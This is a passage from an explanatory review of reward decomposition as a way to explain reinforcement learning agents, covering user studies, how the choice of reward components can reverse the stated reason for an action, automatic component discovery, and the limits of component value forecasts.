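| Everyone who saw reward bars against everyone who didn't | 6.45 | 0.012 | 0.46 |
| Everyone who saw saliency maps against everyone who didn't | 3.00 | 0.086 | 0.31 |

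Reward bars therefore seem to have helped people describe the agent. But the middle row includes people who saw both displays, and only that group did significantly better than the group that saw neither. So the study doesn't establish that reward bars alone are enough.

Reward bars helped some people notice a flaw in the agent, which predicted large penalties for damaging friendly forts even when it was about to attack an enemy. The agent had learned with Sarsa while making random moves, so its values reflected attacks on friendly forts that the finished agent made only when it had no other option. Eight participants pointed out the flaw, and all eight had seen reward bars. This is encouraging for a group with no AI training, although most people who saw the bars still missed the flaw.

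The results for predicting actions were much weaker. No display was consistently best, and participants did not improve over the 14 decisions. On four decisions, at least three quarters of the people with no explanation predicted correctly, which left little room for explanations to help. On two others, where the agent attacked neither the strongest nor the weakest of several similar enemies, every group did worse than the 25 per cent expected from guessing. On one of these two decisions, everyone who saw only reward bars was wrong. The agent's own health was important in that decision, and Anderson and colleagues think participants needed the saliency maps to notice it.

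More information sometimes made predictions worse. On three decisions, the group with both displays was the least accurate and the group with neither was the most accurate. Having both displays also added more time than the sum of what each added alone. The group with both ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 for the other three groups combined.

A good description of an agent's aims doesn't always lead to a good prediction, because the person predicting also has to work out how those aims apply in a new situation. *How to Measure Human-AI Prediction Accuracy in Explainable AI Systems* (2024) uses the same game and four groups to study how to measure such predictions. Scoring answers only as right or wrong, for example, gives no credit to someone who picked the agent's close second choice.

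### Identifying an agent's priorities

In *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Septon, Huber and colleagues (2022) asked people to work out what agents valued rather than predict their actions. They recruited participants online and kept 127 for a motorway driving game and 159 for Ms. Pac-Man. The agents within each game had different reward weights. One driving agent earned 8 points for speeding up, 5 for changing lanes and 1 for using the right-hand lane, while another earned 1, 3 and 8 for the same actions.

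For each pair of components, participants said which one the agent prioritised or whether it was indifferent. Each participant saw one of four explanations. One group watched short videos of randomly sampled situations, and another watched videos of important situations, where the choice of action made a large difference to the agent's predicted reward. The other two groups saw still images of the same two kinds of situation, with reward bars.

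Reward bars significantly improved the share of correct answers in both games. The p-values were between 0.014 and 0.018 for driving and below 0.001 for Ms. Pac-Man. Averaged over all the agents, choosing important situations helped significantly only in Ms. Pac-Man, and only when there were no reward bars. When an agent's priorities were close together, it also seemed to help people who saw reward bars, as in these two comparisons:

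| Explanation | Correctly ranked speed above lane changes | Correctly ranked blue ghosts above normal pills |
|---|---|---|
| Videos, sampled situations | 18% | 12% |
| Videos, important situations | 26% | 30% |
| Reward bars, sampled situations | 44% | 20% |
| Reward bars, important situations | 55% | 31% |

With three possible answers, guessing would be right about 33 per cent of the time. Reward bars raised people's accuracy above that level in the driving example, but no explanation did so for the blue ghosts.

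The task also suited reward bars unusually well, because participants could often answer by finding the tallest bar. Septon and colleagues acknowledge that the method may have fitted the task too closely. In Ms. Pac-Man, they had partly used the agents' Q-values to decide which answers were correct, so the bars showed participants some of the information used to make that decision. The groups also differed in whether they saw videos or still images, which makes it harder to isolate the effect of the bars.

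The component values came from HRA, which uses the own-best rule, so the bars could include rewards that the agent would never collect. The bars could still help people identify the agent's priorities, because a heavily weighted component tends to have a tall bar even when its forecast is wrong. Identifying priorities correctly is therefore weak evidence that participants understood what the agent would do next.

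Participants who saw reward bars answered more questions correctly but did not report a matching increase in confidence or satisfaction. In the driving game, the ratings did not differ between groups. In Ms. Pac-Man, people were no more satisfied with reward bars than with videos of important situations. Groups with either gave average ratings between 5.34 and 5.39, compared with 4.93 for videos of sampled situations.

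A clip of what would have happened after another action can make the bars more useful. In *Explaining Agent Preferences & Behavior*, Septon, Amitai and Amir (2023) showed people clips of the result of an agent's chosen action beside the result of its second choice. In one study, each of 90 people saw a single type of explanation, and in another, 50 people saw all three types, each with a different agent. In both studies, people identified the agent's priorities better with clips and component values together than with either alone. Their confidence and satisfaction again did not differ significantly. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes* (2023), which appears to describe the same two studies more fully, reports that participants judged each agent from four situations.

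Many of these researchers were testing methods they had helped to develop. Juozapaitis and Fern, who helped introduce RDXs, also worked on the strategy-game study, and the teams behind the driving and clip studies designed the combined explanations they tested. Replication by another group would be valuable, especially with a controller that people use in practice.

### Choosing an agent and identifying its goal

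Knowing an agent's priorities may not be enough to choose the right agent for a task. *GANterfactual-RL* (2023) tested game images altered to show what would have made an agent act differently. People who saw them scored 50 per cent of the maximum on a test of how well they understood the agents, compared with 37 per cent in an earlier study of another method. But the images did not help them choose a suitable agent for a given task. The paper also cites a score of 60 per cent for reward decomposition, from a separate study with different participants, but did not test whether reward decomposition helps people choose between agents.

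*A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (2025) asked people to identify four agents' goals in a Pac-Man game: surviving, eating dots, eating power pills and ghosts, or losing a life. One of the four explanation methods it tested summarised Temporal Reward Decomposition, which splits rewards by time instead of by component and predicts the total reward at each future step. Nine people identified at least three goals correctly with this method, compared with 44 using the most successful method, which did not use reward decomposition.

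People could recognise the agent that was trying to lose a life from the sign of its predicted rewards alone. The sign could not distinguish an agent rewarded for eating dots from one rewarded for eating ghosts, since both have positive predicted rewards. Named reward components would distinguish them, but this experiment did not include any.

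## How the choice of components changes the explanation

The people in these studies saw bars for reward components that the designer had chosen. The designer could have split the same total reward in many other ways, and a different split can lead to a different explanation for the same action.

### One decision, two opposite reasons

Suppose a self-driving car comes up behind a lorry. It can change lanes, or stay in its lane and brake hard. Its reward has three terms, and the car's forecasts for the two actions differ by these amounts:

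| Term | Advantage of changing lanes |
|---|---|
| Penalty for hard braking | +4 |
| Progress | −1 |
| Penalty for collisions | −2 |

Changing lanes slows the car's progress a little, because the other lane is slower, and raises the risk of a collision. The total is +1, so the car changes lanes.

Suppose the designer wants only two bars, speed and safety. The braking penalty could belong to speed, because braking loses momentum, or to safety, because a car behind might not stop in time.

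| Braking penalty belongs to | Speed | Safety | Total | Stated reason for changing lanes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | +3 | −2 | +1 | To go faster, at some cost in safety |
| Safety | −1 | +2 | +1 | To be safer, at some cost in speed |

Both charts are arithmetically correct, and the car drives the same way in both cases. The MSX also reverses, with speed as the positive reason in the first case and safety in the second.

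The same thing can happen with any reward. If any function f(s, a) is added to one component and subtracted from another with the same weight, the total stays the same on every step, but the bars change. If F(s, a) is the expected discounted sum of f under the controller's policy, then F(s, a₁) − F(s, a₂) moves from one bar to the other. With a suitable f, the car's bars could be +100 and −99, or any other pair that sums to 1.

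*Learning Independently-Obtainable Reward Functions* (Grimm and Singh, 2019) points out that any task's reward can be split in infinitely many valid ways. Some are uninformative, such as giving each of n components an equal share of the reward, or giving the whole reward to the first component and nothing to the others.

Potential-based shaping is an exception. When the conditions of Ng, Harada and Russell's theorem hold, the discounted sum of the shaping term from state s onward is −Φ(s), whatever the controller does next. Moving such a term from one component to another therefore shifts the bars for all actions equally and leaves every RDX unchanged. Lunar Lander's shaping terms don't meet these conditions, so moving them would change the explanations.

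Moving a term between components leaves the policy unchanged only if the learning rule depends on the total alone, as the joint-best rule does. Under the own-best rule, the move can change the controller's behaviour as well as the explanation.

### What makes a split defensible

The two charts for the car are no longer interchangeable once the designer changes a weight. If the designer doubles the weight on safety, the first split gives 3 − 4 = −1, so the car should brake. The second gives −1 + 4 = +3, which strengthens the case for changing lanes. The choice of split therefore determines what "more safety" would mean.

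A good component stands for something the designer would name, measure and change separately. Hard braking qualifies because passengers and engineers both understand the term, an accelerometer can count the events, and a designer might want a gentler ride without changing the penalty for collisions. It should therefore have its own bar in the explanation. With three bars, the explanation is that the car avoids hard braking despite a higher collision risk and slightly slower progress, and nobody has to decide whether braking belongs under speed.

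Splitting the reward further is not always better. Few designers would want to change the reward for the lander's left leg without changing the right, so one component for both legs is enough. But MO-Gymnasium's single component for all the shaping terms is too coarse, because its bar can't show whether an action brings the lander closer to the pad.

A component can also contain something that its name doesn't mention. Every component of the Disney controller includes the bonus for staying upright, so an action that risks a fall would lower the values for components such as smoothness and hand tracking. Giving the bonus its own component would make explanations clearer, but users could then turn it down by accident.

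A designer can reduce the problem by recording the finest components that make sense and grouping them afterwards. Under a fixed policy, the value of a group is the sum of its members' weighted values, so trying another grouping takes only addition. If the stated reason stays the same under every reasonable grouping, it is fairly secure. If it reverses, as it does for the car, the designer should show the smaller components.

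### Finding components automatically

Sometimes only the total reward is available, because the simulator doesn't expose its parts. Grimm and Singh look for components that a controller can collect independently. They treat each component as a resource and train a separate policy to collect as much of it as possible. A split scores well if each policy collects plenty of its own resource and little of the others:

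J = Σᵢ Uᵢ(πᵢ) − Σᵢ≠ⱼ Uᵢ(πⱼ)

Here πⱼ is the best policy for component j alone, and Uᵢ(πⱼ) is the return it earns on component i, averaged over starting states.

For example, suppose a controller has time to reach one of two treasure chests, each worth 10 points, and ignore discounting.

| Split | Own rewards collected | Other rewards collected | Score J |
|---|---|---|---|
| One chest for each component | 20 | 0 | 20 |
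| Half of each chest for each component | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Both chests for component 1 | 10 | 0 to 10 | 0 to 10 |

In the last row, the second policy can earn no reward, so it may or may not end up at a chest. The first split scores better on the objective, and most people would also choose it.

A neural network divides the reward in each state into positive shares that add up to 1. To find a good split, the algorithm runs every policy for 10 steps from the same starting states, then adjusts the shares to increase J. Meanwhile, the policies keep learning from the changing components. The simulator must be able to return to a chosen state, which is rarely possible with a physical robot.

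The positive shares also prevent the network from recovering a trade-off within a single step, which the designer of a walking robot would want to see. If the robot gains 3 points for progress and loses 2 for energy on the same step, the total is +1. The network can divide this into 0.6 and 0.4, for example, but never into +3 and −2.

Grimm and Singh first tried the method on a 5 × 5 grid with a reward in each corner. With four components, it gave each corner its own component. With three, it grouped the top two corners and separated the bottom two, and with two, it divided the grid into halves. All three results are sensible, but the researchers chose the number of components, so the method doesn't remove all the arbitrariness.

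Training can also get stuck if a component loses all its reward before its policy has learned to collect any. In one run on the grid, all four corners ended up in one component. Giving extra weight to the component with the lowest return made this much less common. In the main experiments, the researchers ran the method four times and kept the split with the highest score.

On three Atari games, the method assigned nearly all of each reward to one component. Even in the least clear-cut case, Seaquest with five components, the largest share averaged about 95 per cent. But the components mostly corresponded to different regions of the screen. A category such as "rewards near the left edge" is clear, but a designer would rarely give it as a reason for wanting something.

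Lin, Zhao and colleagues (2019), in *Distributional Reward Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning*, avoid resetting the simulator. Their network predicts a probability distribution for the return on each component, then combines these into one distribution for the total. For example, if two independent returns are each equally likely to be 0 or 1, the total has a 25 per cent chance of being 0, a 50 per cent chance of being 1 and a 25 per cent chance of being 2.

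This calculation assumes that the returns are independent. They would not be if, for example, the controller always collected exactly one of the two rewards, so that the total was always 1. Wrongly assuming independence changes the calculated spread of the total but not its average. Lin and colleagues also built a version without this assumption, and it performed worse.

Different components can add up to the same total, so matching the total isn't enough to determine them. If the network raises one predicted return by 5 points and lowers another by 5, the total stays the same, as it did when the braking penalty moved from speed to safety. Lin and colleagues therefore add a training term that favours components with different preferred actions. The term compares the predicted distributions of total return for one component's best action and another's, and is designed to make these distributions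 differ.

They tested the method with two and three components on six Atari games. Averaged over three training runs per game, it scored higher than Rainbow, a strong version of DQN. Removing the extra training term clearly reduced the scores, so the term improved performance as well as making the components easier to interpret.

In Seaquest, where the player controls a submarine, one of two components supplied most of the reward when the submarine surfaced with rescued divers and took on oxygen, and the other when it shot sharks. Lin and colleagues then let each component control the submarine alone. The first kept it near the surface, and the second made it attack sharks until the oxygen ran out. The researchers could see what each component made the submarine do, which is better evidence for the components' names than the predictions alone.

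A person still has to name the components. Both methods also favour components that call for different behaviour, so they are unlikely to separate saving fuel from giving passengers a smooth ride, which often call for the same gentle driving. A designer may still want to set the weights of those two objectives independently.

### Splitting existing reward code with a language model

When the reward's source code is available, a language model can propose and name the components. *TalkToAgent* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses several language-model agents to answer questions about a trained controller. If a user asks what the controller's actions are meant to achieve, one agent rewrites the reward function to return several named components instead of one number. The system then simulates the controller from the current state and plots each component's reward over time. It needs a simulator,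 but it doesn't need to retrain the controller or learn component values.

Kim and colleagues tested it on a controller that runs two pumps to keep the water in two tanks at target levels. Just after one change in the target levels, the system's explanation was that the controller was first correcting the level in the second tank and would then reduce the errors in both.

This was an easy test of splitting, because the original reward was already a plain sum of three terms. Two of them penalised errors in the water levels, and the third penalised changes in the pump voltages. Even so, both the generated explanation and the paper describe the third term as "control effort". "Changes in pump voltage" would be more accurate, because a pump running steadily at full power uses a lot of effort but incurs no penalty under this term.

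Kim and colleagues do not report how often the language model splits a reward wrongly. Their main accuracy figure, 97.5 per cent for GPT-4.1 with a few examples in its instructions, measures how often the system chose the right type of explanation for a question. They also found that a debugging agent reduced the number of failures when the model wrote alternative control policies. An agent in the system checks generated code, but its published instructions mention only policies.

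An engineer can catch some errors by running the original and rewritten functions on the same recorded steps and checking that the components add up to the original reward. But both groupings of the car's braking penalty would pass this check, and so would two components with their names swapped. To check that the names are right, the engineer can vary one quantity at a time, such as the water level in one tank, and see which components change.

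### Which parts of the state drive a component

Even well-named components don't show what the controller is responding to. A low value for safety could come from the lorry ahead, a car behind or a shadow on the road. Lu, Zhao and colleagues (2024) address this in *Causal State Distillation for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* by learning which parts of the state matter for each component.

Their example from the Atari game Gopher shows why an ordinary saliency map may not be enough. The player is a farmer who earns 0.8 points for hitting a gopher and 0.15 for filling a hole. A map of the pixels that affected the hole-filling component's value highlighted the scoreboard, which changes only after the farmer has earned the points. Training the network to also predict immediate rewards moved the highlights to more relevant areas, but the agent's score fell by about 8 per cent.

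The full method learns a mask for each component, which hides part of the state. The visible part must contain enough information to predict the component's reward, but training also pushes each mask to show as little as possible and to overlap little with the others. The researchers also alter details they know to be irrelevant, such as the displayed score, and train the network's internal description of the state to stay the same. This step requires someone to identify at least some irrelevant details in advance.

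The two versions are R-Mask and Q-Mask. In R-Mask, the masks only need to keep enough of the state to predict the reward, and the controller still receives the full state. R-Mask can work from the total reward alone, but researchers must then inspect the masks to see which component each represents. Q-Mask uses known components and gives each value head only the part of the state that its mask leaves visible.

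To test whether R-Mask's masks contained the information the controller needed, Lu and colleagues checked how often the controller chose the same action from the masked state as from the full state. They compared the full method with a version that did not encourage small, separate masks.

| Game | Masks | Approximate share of the state kept | Same action chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | Small and separate | 11% | 85% |
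| Gopher | Unrestricted | 49% | 80% |
| Ms. Pac-Man | Small and separate | 44% | 66% |
| Ms. Pac-Man | Unrestricted | 93% | 88% |

In Gopher, the small masks were both easier to read and more faithful to the controller's choices. In Ms. Pac-Man, applying them would have changed about one in three of the controller's choices, so the visible area can't be relied on as a full account of the decision. The rewards in that game depend on one another, since eating an energy pill makes the ghosts edible. Lu and colleagues found that this dependence made the rewards harder to predict.

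A simpler test used a 4 × 4 grid where the correct masks were known. The agent gained 2 points for reaching a treasure and lost 2 for landing on a monster, so the correct mask shows the agent and the treasure for one component, and the agent and the monster for the other. Q-Mask came close to these masks. R-Mask predicted the rewards fairly well, but its treasure mask still included the monster's position, so accurate predictions don't guarantee a correct mask. On the Atari games, however, Q-Mask's masks included more irrelevant objects than R-Mask's, so neither version can be assumed to give better masks.

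Changing the state and watching the response tests either kind of picture more directly. Lu and colleagues describe how Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2020) did this in Breakout, where the player knocks out bricks with a ball. Saliency maps highlighted a tunnel through the bricks, which suggested that the agent was aiming for it. When the researchers mirrored the nearby bricks, the highlight disappeared, which counted against that explanation. For a robot, an engineer could move one obstacle in simulation and see whether the safety value changes.

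These methods show which inputs matter, but not how the network calculates a value from them. An engineer who needs to know that has to study the network's internal workings.

### Limits that remain with a good split

A component value is a forecast of the reward the controller will collect from that component. Comparing the forecast with the reward collected tests it only for the action the controller chose. To test the forecast for a rejected action, a simulator has to return to the same state, take that action and then follow the policy.

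This check may need many runs. Suppose the safety return has a standard deviation of 20 points. After 100 independent runs of each action, the difference between the averages has a standard error of 2.8 points, too large to confirm a safety difference of 2 points. Reducing the error to 0.5 points would take 3,200 runs of each action. Using the same random events for both actions usually reduces the number of runs needed.

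Like any re-scoring, the calculation with a doubled safety weight assumed that the car would otherwise drive as before. A car trained with the new weight might have kept further back and never faced the choice. To find out how it would drive, the designer has to retrain the controller or use a weight-conditioned policy.

**Missing objectives.** A reward that ignores passengers' motion sickness will never produce a bar for it, however ill the passengers feel. The designer can add a component with a weight of zero and learn its value alongside the others. As MacGlashan and colleagues note, the weights are separate from the predictions, so the new head can forecast motion sickness without adding anything to the composite value. (If the heads share hidden layers, training the extra one may still affect the others slightly.)

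The designer should plot the unweighted value, since the weighted bar will always be zero. This value shows a consequence of the action rather than a reason for it, because the controller isn't trying to prevent motion sickness. This only works for objectives that somebody has thought of, but test rides and passenger complaints can reveal others.

In Q-learning and SAC-D, the policy comes directly from the learned values, so a difference between two component values is closely connected to the controller's choice of action. PPO instead learns its policy from sampled returns. An engineer can fit component Q-functions to a finished PPO controller, but those functions played no part in its training.

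Component value estimates can correctly forecast what each action leads to even if they don't fit the controller's choices. The engineer can check the fit by counting how often the chosen action has the highest summed value. An RDX with a negative total means that the rejected action scored higher. Either the estimates are wrong or the policy has not learned to take the better action, and in both cases the positive bars do not explain the choice. If explanations are important from the start, the designer can choose an algorithm that trains the policy on the component values.
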